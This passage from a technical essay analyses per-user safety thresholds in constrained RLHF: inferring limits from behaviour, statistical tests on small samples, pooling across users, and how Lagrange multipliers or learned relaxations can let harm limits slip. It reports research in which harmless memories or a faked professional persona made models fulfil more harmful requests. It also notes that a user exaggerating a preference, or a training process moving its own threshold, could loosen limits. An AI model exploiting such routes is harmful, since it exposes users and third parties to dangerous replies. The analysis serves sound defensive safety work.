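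It would be better to keep the threshold and change the cost, so that responses about pathogens count as harmless for this researcher and all other responses are scored as before. A user's profession is a good reason to do this when the danger is misuse against others, because it makes a legitimate purpose more likely. It doesn't justify a looser limit on self-harm, since doctors and nurses can also be in crisis. For risks that fall only on the user, informed consent is more relevant than profession.

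### Limits inferred from conversations

Checking credentials takes effort, and most users have none to show, so a system might instead infer each user's limit from their behavior. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a system that does this without retraining the model. One component extracts a profile from the chat history, and another uses the profile to score each new request for risk from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the system allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses it but offers an alternative, or refuses it outright. Using the profile can tighten limits for some people and loosen them for others.

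Evidence on personal memory suggests that looser limits for some users would often be mistakes. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models with five memory systems, sending the same harmful requests with and without memories of earlier, harmless conversations. Memory raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled in all 25 combinations, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. GPT-4o fulfilled 14.5% without memory and 24.5% to 29.3% with it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%.

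Guo and colleagues call the effect intent legitimation, meaning that harmless facts about a person supply an innocent explanation for a dangerous request. In one example, a user had earlier talked about hiking, and the model mistook a harmful request for a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. When the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as illness or money trouble, harmful compliance rose mainly for requests on that theme. In one model, memories also moved the internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

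These findings are evidence against inferring looser limits from a user's behaviour. A history of harmless talk about a subject would be the reason to relax the limits, but that same kind of history misled these models. It is also easy to fake. Anyone can sound like a nurse for a few conversations, and the resulting instructions are as dangerous to third parties as they would be without those conversations. A system that learned its limits this way could also relax most for the person who most needs protection. When Guo and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests to suit each simulated user, the largest increase was for a character who had lost family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support, and the smallest was for one who mostly discussed daily routines.

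Some of the harm from adding memory can be reversed. Harmful compliance by GPT-4o mini fell by 27% on average when a system first checked whether any memories might excuse the request and then reminded the model not to use them that way. With two of the three memory systems tested, compliance fell below the rate without memory. The third became noticeably worse at using its memories for ordinary questions.

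The experiments used partly synthetic conversations and single requests, with an automatic judge. They changed what the model remembered and left its thresholds alone, so the application to thresholds is an inference. It supports an asymmetric rule. If $\hat d_u$ is the limit that a system infers from behaviour, the developer can use

$$d_u = \min(d, \hat d_u)$$

so that behaviour can tighten the limit but never loosen it. A wrong guess then costs the user some helpfulness, which is a real but smaller harm. The developer would also need to keep $d_u$ out of reach of the training process, which could otherwise move the threshold to suit the model.

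Asking users for information is often better than inferring it. Wu and colleagues built a system that asks the user a few questions before answering and stops when it estimates that it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised the mean safety score from 2.86 to 3.77, most of the way to the score the models reached with the user's full profile. People can lie, but a lie does little harm to others if the answers can only tighten the limit.

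## Checking one user's constraint with little data

The worked examples assumed that each user's average cost was known. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from samples to decide whether it meets the user's threshold, and most users supply few samples.

### Three quantities, two of them scarce

A user's average cost is an average over the user's prompts of an average over the model's responses to each prompt:

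$$C_u = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $D_u$ is the distribution of prompts that user $u$ sends, and the policy $\pi_u$ depends on the user's reward $r_u$. A developer learns the reward from the user's comparisons, and most people make few of them. The prompt distribution comes from the user's requests, which are also few and seldom risky. Estimating the policy's cost on a given prompt takes no more data from the user, because the developer can generate a thousand responses and score them with the shared cost model.

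Extra computation helps only up to a point. Suppose the average cost varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4, and the costs of responses to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 3. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the standard error of the estimated average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{n} + \frac{3^2}{nK}}$$

For 20 prompts with one response each, this is 1.12. With 100 responses per prompt it falls to 0.90, and sampling more responses to the same 20 prompts cannot bring it below 0.89.

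*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves an error bound for an estimated multiplier, also with separate terms for the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt. If costs lie between −10 and +10, then at 95% confidence the prompt term alone allows an error in the average cost of about 16 points with 20 prompts and 2.9 points with 1,000. With 20 prompts, this worst-case bound is nearly uninformative because the full range of costs is only 20 points.

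The problem is worse when risky prompts are rare. If 1% of a user's requests are risky, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none. As a precaution, the same paper suggests resampling the prompts many times, computing a multiplier for each resample, and using one from the upper end of the range. This wouldn't help if the original sample had no risky prompts, because the resamples would have none either.

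A poorly estimated reward affects the check less. Suppose user A from the two-user example compares a harmful and a harmless response 20 times. A's true gain is 1, but the standard error of the estimate is 0.5, so the estimate could easily be 0.2 or 1.8. With a separate constraint, A's multiplier cancels the error, as it would if A exaggerated. The harm rate stays at 10%, and the only effect is that A's responses fit A's tastes less well.

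### How much data one person supplies

The PRISM dataset of conversations with people in 75 countries gives an idea of how much feedback a cooperative user provides. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 68,371 rated responses from 1,500 people, or about 46 per person. The average participant sent 18 messages over five or six conversations. Participants rated up to four responses to the first message of each conversation and two to each later one. These ratings give at most about 45 pairwise comparisons per person, with up to six for the same message.

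The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, and few users of a consumer product would rate responses for that long unpaid. The researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial, so the prompts don't show what a person would ask in an ordinary week.

Forty-six ratings per person may not be enough to personalize much. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the same people back two years later. They had trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another with the P-RLHF method, which gives each person an embedding. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which, as well as to a generic model and one given personal information in its prompt. They preferred the two fine-tuned models to the others, but the personal embeddings added only a marginal gain over pooled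 training. The experiment does not show whether the gain was small because participants supplied too little data, because their tastes changed over the two years, or because they mostly agreed with one another.

A user's own prompts are the data in shortest supply, and simulated requests would be a poor substitute for them. In the same study, GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real people did, but they raised different topics and were much more alike than the real participants.

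An estimate from few comparisons can still come with a reliable measure of its uncertainty. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) merges several specialized models using weights inferred from one user's choices. In simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. The simulated users chose according to the method's own assumptions, and real users may not. Intervals with accurate coverage can also be too wide to be useful.

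### What a run of harmless replies proves

Suppose a developer samples 20 replies to a user's prompts and finds none harmful. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%$$

If none of 20 replies to a user is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on that user's rate of harmful replies is still about one in seven. If one of the 20 is harmful, the bound rises to 21.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 replies if none is harmful, or 473 if one is.

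These figures hold for one user at a time. If a million users all had harm rates above their limits and the developer tested each at 95% confidence, up to 50,000 would pass by chance. To cover all users at once, the developer can use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. Splitting the permitted 5% equally among a million users leaves 0.000005% for each. Showing a rate below 1% then takes 1,673 clean replies per user.

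| Clean replies per user | Upper bound for one user | Upper bound holding for a million users at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 1,673 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Covering a million users takes only 5.6 times as many replies per user as covering one, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Getting even 299 independent replies for one person is harder. Replies to the same prompt don't count as independent here, since 299 clean replies to one question about gardening show only that the model handles that question safely.

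Average costs need a different bound because a cost can take many values. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_u \le \bar c + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $n$ sampled costs. With costs from −10 to +10, 20 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5. That is larger than the thresholds of 0 and −3 that Dai and colleagues used. To show that a user's average is below −3, the sample average would have to be below −8.5. Reducing the margin to 1 takes 600 samples. Safe RLHF's costs have no fixed range, so a developer would also have to clip them before the bound applied.

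### A separate safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds a statistical test into Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets and trains a candidate model on the first. It then generates responses to the second set, which training never uses, and scores them with the cost model. From $m$ scores with average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes the upper bound

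$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. If $U$ is at or below the threshold, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the previous model. The chance of returning a model that violates the constraint is at most $\delta$, which the experiments set at 10%.

A model trained to sit exactly at the threshold would fail this test about 90% of the time. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a stricter, pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus $K(\delta)$ standard deviations must stay below the threshold:

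$$K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $B$ is the number of samples in a training batch. The factors of 4 and 2 worked well in the paper's experiments. They make the check more cautious because training repeats it many times, which makes a lucky result more likely.

The experiments used three small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 runs with 1,000 training samples each, every candidate passed the test and none turned out to be unsafe on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. Because the test never rejected a candidate, these runs don't show how it handles an unsafe one.

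Another experiment used 72,000 training samples, 4,000 test samples and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4o mini also compared the two methods' responses to 100 other prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

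### The same test with 20 samples

The margins are small for a whole population but become large for one user. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the test adds 0.10 to the average cost with 4,000 samples and 1.5 with 20. The margin in training grows too. With a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 test samples, the model's average cost must be about 2.5 points below the threshold. With 20 samples in both the batch and the test set, it must be 8.9 points below, so the model's average cost for a user with a threshold of −3 would have to be about −11.9.

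In the two-user example, where a harmful reply has a cost of 1 and a harmless one 0, the same margin lowers the permitted harm rate from 10% to about 0.3%. The weight on harm would have to rise from 1 to 4.6 for user A and from 3 to 6.6 for user B. A new user would then get a much more cautious model than a long-standing user with the same tastes.

Despite this caution, the test can be too lenient with small samples, because the t distribution is accurate only when the sample average is roughly normal. Suppose a user's limit is a 2% harm rate and the true rate is 5%. A sample of 20 replies has no harmful ones 36% of the time. The average and the standard deviation are then both zero, so $U$ is zero and the model passes. The chance of wrongly approving this model is therefore at least 36%, rather than the intended 10%.

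The paper notes that the t-test relies on large samples and offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. With 20 replies scored 0 or 1, Hoeffding's margin is 24 percentage points, so no user's model could pass a 2% limit. If all 20 replies are clean, the exact upper bound at the same confidence level is 10.9%, which is still above the limit. A valid test on 20 replies would return "No Solution Found" for every new user. The natural fallback is the model without personalization, which the developer can test on population data, although that test doesn't establish how the model behaves on this user's prompts.

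The guarantee also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A diagnosis or the loss of a job can change one person's prompts in a day, while a population's prompts usually drift slowly.

### A common set of risky prompts

A developer can avoid most of the shortage by testing every user's model on the same prompts. Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be a fixed set of risky prompts. The constraint for user $u$ becomes

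$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u(\cdot\mid x_j)}\big[c(x_j,y)\big] \le d_u$$

Dai and colleagues similarly compared their models on the same evaluation prompts. They wrote some of the prompts to cover the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets, and used held-out prompts from their own adversarial attacks for the rest. In personalized training, the comparison would be between the versions of the model that different users receive.

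Because the prompts are fixed, the only sampling error comes from the responses, and the developer can make it as small as desired by sampling more of them. With 500 prompts, four responses to each and the same standard deviation of 3 as before, the standard error is 0.07. With the user's own 20 prompts, it could not fall below 0.89. Each check of all users requires 2,000 responses per user, or two billion for a million users.

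A common set of prompts also keeps the cost model's arbitrary offset from making the same threshold stricter for a nurse than for a gardener. Both users' models answer the same prompts, so the offset adds the same amount to both average costs.

The optimization guarantees of Latham and Moharrami cover this case, because they apply to a known distribution of prompts or to a fixed set that defines the objective. Latham and Moharrami say that extending the guarantees from a sample to the wider population needs further analysis. A developer who treats the common set as the constraint itself doesn't need that analysis, but the constraint then describes the model's behaviour on those prompts, not the harm a user receives.

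The two are related. Let $q_u$ be the share of the user's prompts that are risky, $h_u$ the harm rate on those prompts and $h'_u$ the rate on all others. The user's overall harm rate is

$$q_u h_u + (1-q_u)\,h'_u$$

A user's overall rate of harmful replies is at most $h_u$, the rate on risky prompts, as long as ordinary prompts lead to harmful replies no more often than risky ones. This holds whatever share $q_u$ of the user's prompts is risky, so a developer can limit the user's overall harm without knowing $q_u$. If $h_u$ is 2% and 1% of a user's prompts are risky, the user receives a harmful reply to a risky prompt about once in 5,000 requests. The argument assumes that the user's risky prompts resemble the test prompts.

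### What the common prompts miss

Some requests are dangerous only when a particular person makes them, like those in the benchmark of In and colleagues. A general test set will contain few of these, and the shared cost model will probably score the responses to them as safe. If a user has disclosed an illness or an addiction, a developer could add prompts on that subject. Adding the user's own risky requests would also help, even if there are only three or four.

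Testing with single prompts also misses harm that builds up over a long conversation. Dai and colleagues list their framework's restriction to single-turn conversations as something to extend. At a minimum, the test should include the user's stored memories, because Guo and colleagues found that harmless memories made models fulfil more harmful requests.

If training adjusts each user's multiplier on the same prompts later used to test whether the model is safe, the model can learn to behave well on those prompts in particular. HC-RLHF prevents this by keeping the two sets of prompts separate. The developer therefore needs one set for adjusting multipliers and a regularly renewed one for the final check, because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use.

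Errors in the cost model are harder to deal with because extra samples don't reduce them. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used to compare all three rounds of Safe RLHF agreed with 85.83% of the safety labels and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly by harm. Suppose it wrongly flags 14.2% of harmless replies and misses 14.2% of harmful ones. A language model that never gives a harmful reply would appear to have a harm rate of 14.2%, and one with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 14.9%. To enforce a 1% limit, the developer would have to know the cost model's error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

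If the cost model misses harm only at random and never raises a false alarm, the problem looks smaller. After 299 replies with none flagged, the upper bound on the true rate of harmful replies rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. But if a user's harmful replies all concern a subject where the model misses harm, none would be flagged, however many replies were sampled.

People can find such errors by labelling a sample of replies. This takes less labelling when users share one cost model, because each correction applies to all of them. A second automatic judge is a less reliable check. When *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* raised the multiplier for a small Llama model from 0 to 0.6, the cost model scored the selected responses as much safer, but GPT-4o mini's ratings hardly changed. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o mini failing to separate helpfulness from harmlessness.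 Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but only human labels could show which judge was more accurate.

### Borrowing data from other users

Partial pooling is another way to compensate for small samples. It estimates a user's average cost as a weighted mean of the user's own average $\bar c_u$ and the population's average $\bar C$:

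$$\tilde C_u = \alpha\,\bar c_u + (1-\alpha)\,\bar C, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples from the user, $s$ is the standard deviation of that user's costs, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of users' true average costs. The weight on the user's own data grows with $n$ and $\tau$.

Suppose the population's average is −6, $\tau$ is 1.5, $s$ is 5 and a user's 20 replies average −2. Then the weight $\alpha$ is 0.64 and the pooled estimate is −3.4. At a threshold of −3, the user fails on personal data alone but passes on the pooled estimate. Pooling reduces the standard error from 1.12 to 0.90, which puts the 95% upper bound on the pooled estimate at about −2.0. The user would still fail a test that used this bound.

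Pooling is more accurate on average, and in this example it reduces the mean squared error across users by 36%. The gain can be larger with harm rates. If population data justify treating a new user as though 49 clean replies were already on record, then 20 clean replies to that user give an upper bound of 4.2% on their harm rate instead of 13.9%, with the improvement coming entirely from other users' replies.

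Pooling is dangerous for people who are unlike the rest of the population. Consider a user with a true average of −1, well above the threshold of −3. A check based only on 20 samples from this user would wrongly pass them about 4% of the time. The pooled estimate would do so 38% of the time, because it pulls every result toward the population's safe average. The weight given to that average depends on the typical spread between users, so it doesn't adjust for someone far outside that spread. The people most at risk from harmful replies are likely to be among these unusual users.

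A safer rule is to require both the pooled estimate and the personal average to meet the threshold. A typical user with a true average of −6 would then fail only about 0.4% of the time. However, users who narrowly meet the constraint would fail more often. Someone with a true average of −4 would fail 19% of the time, compared with under 1% for the pooled estimate alone. Pooling toward users who send similar prompts, instead of toward everyone, would also help if the developer has enough of them. When a noisy estimate is used to update the multiplier during training, its errors accumulate over many updates.

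### Shared structure in rewards

Developers already use a form of pooling to learn rewards, where mistakes are less serious. If a pooled reward is wrong for a user, the replies have the wrong tone, and the user's later comparisons can correct the error.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, start from a common reward model and adjust its weights for each person. The adjustment for user $i$ is a product of two thin matrices,

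$$\Delta\Theta_i = B\,W_i$$

where $B$ has $d_1$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W_i$ has $k$ rows and $d_2$ columns. Everyone shares $B$, which describes the directions in which people's rewards tend to differ, and $W_i$ describes where one person lies along those directions. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with $d_1 d_2$ if the developer trains all the weights separately, and with $k(d_1/N + d_2)$ if $N$ people share $B$.

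For example, if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 4,096, $k$ is 8 and there are 1,000 people, the first quantity is 16.8 million and the second is about 33,000. Sharing $B$ halves the second quantity, which would be about 66,000 if each person had a separate $B$. Adding more users would not reduce it much further, because each still needs a separate $W_i$. The earlier method of Park and colleagues learns only $k$ numbers for each person, which reduces the quantity to about 41. These figures are not actual numbers of comparisons, but with 46 ratings per person, a method that fits a handful of personal numbers is far more realistic. The PRISM-X experiment used embeddings of this kind, each a weighted mixture of shared components.

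Sharing structure across users saves data, but the error bound is larger for unusual people. The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for each user includes the squared distance between that person's true adjustment and its best approximation within the shared structure, and more data does not reduce this term.

In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones. Shared structure can fit both users only if it includes a direction for formality.

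Liu and colleagues tested their method on the five people who had made the most comparisons in a public dataset of Reddit summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each, over a hundred times what a PRISM participant supplied. With Llama 3 8B, the method predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J, an older model, it predicted 66.93%, compared with 66.13%. These gains are small even with plenty of data, and they are weak evidence of how the method would perform for a million people with a few dozen ratings each.

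A developer can check whether the personal part of a reward model has learned anything. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) represents each user's reward as a shared direction plus a personal deviation. It compares how well the full model and the shared direction alone predict the user's held-out choices. It also compares the user's own fitted direction with one fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. If the personal terms don't improve accuracy, they don't generalize beyond the data used to fit them. The check needs many users because holding out a fifth of one person's 46 ratings leaves only nine to test on, and a single changed answer would move that person's accuracy by 11 percentage points.

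## How a personal multiplier can relax when it should not

An estimate of a user's average cost affects training only through the dual update, which raises or lowers the user's multiplier at each step. A falling multiplier is often welcome because the user gets more helpful and more personal responses. But the multiplier can also fall when the user's responses are unsafe, or when nobody has measured whether they are. How long it then stays too low depends on the form of the update.

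### Two dual updates

Write $J$ for a user's mean cost minus the threshold, so that a positive $J$ is a violation and a negative $J$ is slack. With step size $\alpha$, the plain update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha J)$$

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda J$$

This is gradient ascent on the Lagrangian's term $\lambda J$, with $\ln\lambda$ as the variable. It keeps the multiplier positive without clipping, but the factor $\lambda$ on the right shrinks each step as the multiplier falls. Taking exponentials and inverting gives

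$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,e^{-\alpha\lambda J} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} - \alpha J$$

The inverse of the multiplier therefore changes by about $-\alpha J$ per update.

In the third round of Safe RLHF, the multiplier started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.04. Suppose a user's mean cost stays 3 points below the threshold, so $J=-3$. The plain multiplier falls by 0.12 per update and reaches zero on the ninth. Under the Safe RLHF rule, $1/\lambda$ grows by about 0.12 per update, so after 200 updates it is about 25 and the multiplier is about 0.04. The table shows how many updates with $J=+3$ each rule then needs to bring the multiplier back to 1.

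| Quiet updates ($J=-3$) | Plain multiplier | Updates to return to 1 | Safe RLHF multiplier | Updates to return to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 9 | 0.14 | 52 |
| 200 | 0 | 9 | 0.04 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9 | 0.008 | about 1,000 |

The plain rule stops at zero, so its recovery time doesn't depend on how long the quiet period lasted. Under the Safe RLHF rule, recovery takes about as many updates as the quiet period did. After 200 quiet updates and 100 violating ones, the multiplier is still below 0.08. With $\beta=1$, the penalty at that value divides the odds of a harmful response with cost +3, relative to a safe one with cost −3, by about 1.6, compared with about 400 at $\lambda=1$. The moving average that Safe RLHF uses to estimate $J$ delays the recovery a little more.

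The Safe RLHF rule changes the multiplier slowly when it is small and abruptly when it is large. Starting from 1, ten updates at $J=+3$ take the multiplier past 100, compared with 2.2 under the plain rule. Normally, responses become safer and $J$ shrinks long before that. But if no policy can meet a user's constraint, $J$ never reaches zero, and even a steady violation of 0.5 would send the multiplier towards infinity within about 50 updates.

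### A user who asks nothing risky for months

Suppose a developer retrains one user's adapter and updates the multiplier once a day. From the start of January the user asks only for recipes, and every reply scores −6 against a threshold of −3. By 20 July the Safe RLHF multiplier is about 0.04. The user then falls ill and starts asking about medication doses, and the replies average 0, which is 3 points over the threshold. In late October the multiplier is still below 0.08, whereas the plain rule would have restored it to 1 by the end of July.

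Under either rule, the model answers the first dangerous question with almost no penalty on harm. The multiplier also recovers only if the new questions push the user's average over the threshold. If one prompt in ten is risky and its reply scores +10 while the other replies still score −6, the average is −4.4. The safe replies offset the harmful one (safety compensation), so the constraint still holds and the multiplier keeps falling.

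This matters less with a single multiplier for the whole population. The training prompts in Safe RLHF always included risky ones, so slack in the cost constraint is good evidence of safety. Dai and colleagues report that in the third round, when the model was already safe enough, training tended to maintain harmlessness instead of increasing it.

### Real slack and missing data

Some users should have a multiplier of zero. User B in the first worked example preferred refusals to harmful answers, so B's model met the threshold without a penalty. In *L3Ms*, a study of fine-tuning under several constraints, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) note that a harmlessness constraint has no effect on a model that is already harmless enough, whereas a fixed weight on harmlessness would keep penalizing the model.

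Slack on the recipe prompts is different, because none could have drawn a harmful reply. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can train the user's model with no penalty and score its replies to risky prompts. If the average score stays under the threshold, a zero multiplier is right for this user. Otherwise, the slack came from missing data.

Sampling error can have a similar effect on a user who does send risky prompts. Suppose every update uses the same 20 prompts, and they make the user's average cost look 1 point lower than it is, an ordinary error for a sample of that size. The multiplier then settles where the estimated average equals the threshold, so the true average is 1 point above it. More training on the same prompts would not reveal the error.

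### A multiplier that minimizes the policy's loss

The policy is trained to minimize a loss, which for one user is minus the reward plus $\lambda J$, while the multiplier must be updated to maximize $\lambda J$. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained training as a special case of training against the worst objective in a given set, where each multiplier value defines one objective.

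A developer can easily lose this opposition when a network computes $\lambda_u$ from the user's embedding. If one optimizer minimizes the whole loss over all the weights, the multiplier follows

$$\lambda_u \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda_u - \alpha J)$$

For a user with $J=+3$, a multiplier of 1 drops to zero in nine updates because the model's responses to that user are too harmful. For a user with slack, the multiplier grows without limit, since a larger weight on a negative $J$ lowers the loss. Many implementations use a harm measure that is never negative, such as the share of harmful responses with no threshold subtracted, so every user's multiplier can only fall.

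Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$, as Safe RLHF does, makes the error harder to predict. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\lambda$ then has the same sign as the reward plus $J$, so the direction in which $\lambda$ moves depends on the arbitrary zero point of the user's reward.

The usual training curves would look normal, because the loss falls and the reward rises. The developer can fix the problem without reducing helpfulness by blocking the policy's gradient from reaching the multiplier and giving the multiplier an update with the opposite sign.

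### A threshold that training can move

A multiplier also falls if the threshold rises to meet the user's cost. In resilient constrained learning this is deliberate. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, start from the observation that developers often choose limits before they know whether a model can meet them. They add a relaxation $u \ge 0$ to each limit and a cost $h(u)$ for using it. For one user the constraint becomes $C_u \le d_u + u$, and training subtracts $h(u)$ from the objective. Each step updates the model, then the relaxation, then the multiplier:

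$$u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; u - \eta_u\,(h'(u) - \lambda_u)\big), \qquad \lambda_u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_u + \eta_\lambda\,(C_u - d_u - u)\big)$$

The relaxation stops growing when its marginal cost $h'(u)$ equals the multiplier, that is, when loosening the limit slightly more would raise $h$ by as much as it would improve the objective. With the quadratic cost $h(u) = \frac{\gamma}{2}u^2$, this gives $u = \lambda_u/\gamma$, a relation that *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives for constraints on a transformer's layers. With a linear cost, the method reduces to a fixed penalty, as long as the constrained losses are not negative. With no cost, the relaxation grows until the constraint has no effect.

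Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon want difficult constraints to relax most, and they measure difficulty by how much the objective would gain from a looser limit. To apply this to personal rewards, suppose both thresholds in the two-user example are 10% and $\gamma$ is 20.

| User | Gain from a harmful response | Harm rate with a fixed limit | Harm rate with a learned relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 13.4% |
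| B | 3 | 10% | 20.7% |
| B, with the reward doubled | 6 | 10% | 32.6% |

The user who most wants harmful responses gets the largest relaxation, and a user can get a looser limit by exaggerating that preference. If relaxation were not penalized, B's limit would rise to 69.1%, the harm rate with no penalty on harm. B's multiplier would then be zero, and B would appear to meet the constraint in a log that recorded only the multiplier and the measured slack.

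The method was designed for problems where limits are hard to meet for more innocent reasons. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) limits a forecasting model's error at each future time step, with a separate multiplier and relaxation for each. It compares ordinary, constrained and resilient training in 288 settings, with up to 720 steps per forecast. The constraints evened out the errors across steps while the average error stayed comparable. This is evidence that training can handle hundreds of multipliers and relaxations at once. But B's limit is hard to meet because of B's reward, not because of the data, as it is for distant time steps.

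Learned relaxation suits users whose limit is unreachable because the cost model scores even plain refusals as harmful. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon show that it turns an impossible constraint into one the model can meet. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, applies the same idea when the developer has not set the limits before training. For a harm limit, a developer could restrict the relaxation to users who fail the refusal check described earlier, fix $h$ outside training, and record $u$ for each user.

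### A cap below the multiplier a user needs

A cap on $\lambda_u$ can stop the multiplier from rising as far as it should, as the earlier cap of 2 did for user B. Liu, Wu and colleagues state that a constrained problem is equivalent to its version with bounded multipliers if the bounded range contains an optimal multiplier and some policy meets the constraints with a margin. B's optimal multiplier is 3, so any cap of 3 or more would leave B's limit intact.

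A developer can choose a safe cap on the multiplier without solving the constrained problem. The earlier bound is the gap between the best constrained objective and a safe policy's objective, divided by the safe policy's slack. Replacing the best constrained objective with the best unconstrained one, which the Gibbs formula gives directly, can only make the bound larger. The resulting caps are $(1.07 + 0.105)/0.10 = 11.7$ for B and 2.6 for A, and neither binds at the solution.

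Caps also remove a warning sign. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) notes that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates a constraint the model cannot satisfy. With a cap, the developer has to look for users whose multiplier is at the cap while $J$ is still positive.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for missing data is to measure $J$ on the common set of risky prompts described in the previous section, kept separate from the prompts for the final check. The recipe user's multiplier then stays at the level that user's model needs, whatever the user asks. A user whose unpenalized model is safe on those prompts still gets a multiplier of zero, so the constraint does not affect users with real slack. It does affect users who prefer harmful responses but would never have requested one. Unless the developer rectifies the cost, these users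 also get more guarded replies to harmless questions. A developer who also updates on the user's own prompts can use the larger of the two values of $J$, so that a low value on one set of prompts does not mask a violation found on the other.

A floor under the multiplier takes fewer resources to run. With a floor of 0.5, the Safe RLHF rule returns the multiplier to 1 after 9 violating updates, however long the quiet period lasted. Suppose a user's reward is 1 point lower for a harmful response than for a harmless one, with the usual 10% reference harm rate and $\beta=1$. The floor then cuts the harm rate from 3.9% to 2.4% and lowers the user's objective by only 0.003. But if the developer keeps Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$, the same floor reduces the weight on the user's reward to two thirds on every prompt. For a user who needed no penalty, the loss of personalization would be far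 larger than the gain in safety. A floor therefore works best with a rectified cost and without that division.

Dhillon and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier, which in effect gives each constraint a weight that depends on its current slack. For one user the weight is

$$\frac{\mu}{\max(d_u - C_u,\; \mu^2)}$$

where $\mu$ sets the barrier's strength. With $\mu=0.1$, the weight is 0.03 at a slack of 3, 1 at a slack of 0.1, and 10 once the user is over the limit. It depends only on the current average, so a long quiet period causes no delay. The barrier holds users back from their limit, though. B's harm rate would settle at 7.0% instead of 10%. Dhillon and colleagues shrink $\mu$ during training, which removes this cost and, for users with slack, most of the protection. They report that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate in their experience. Both methods met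 the constraints, but the barrier did better on the main task. Their models each served a single application and had no per-user limits.

A third option is to add a non-negative personal multiplier to a shared one, as in the shared budget with a ceiling. The recipe user's addition may decay to zero, but the shared part stays in place because it depends on everyone's data. This option is worse for people who need less than the shared weight. With the 15% ceiling, A's weight on cost was 1.75, although A's own 10% limit would require only 1, and A's objective was 0.03 instead of 0.10. If millions of harmless conversations dominate the population average, the shared multiplier can decay like a personal one, so it should also be computed from risky prompts.

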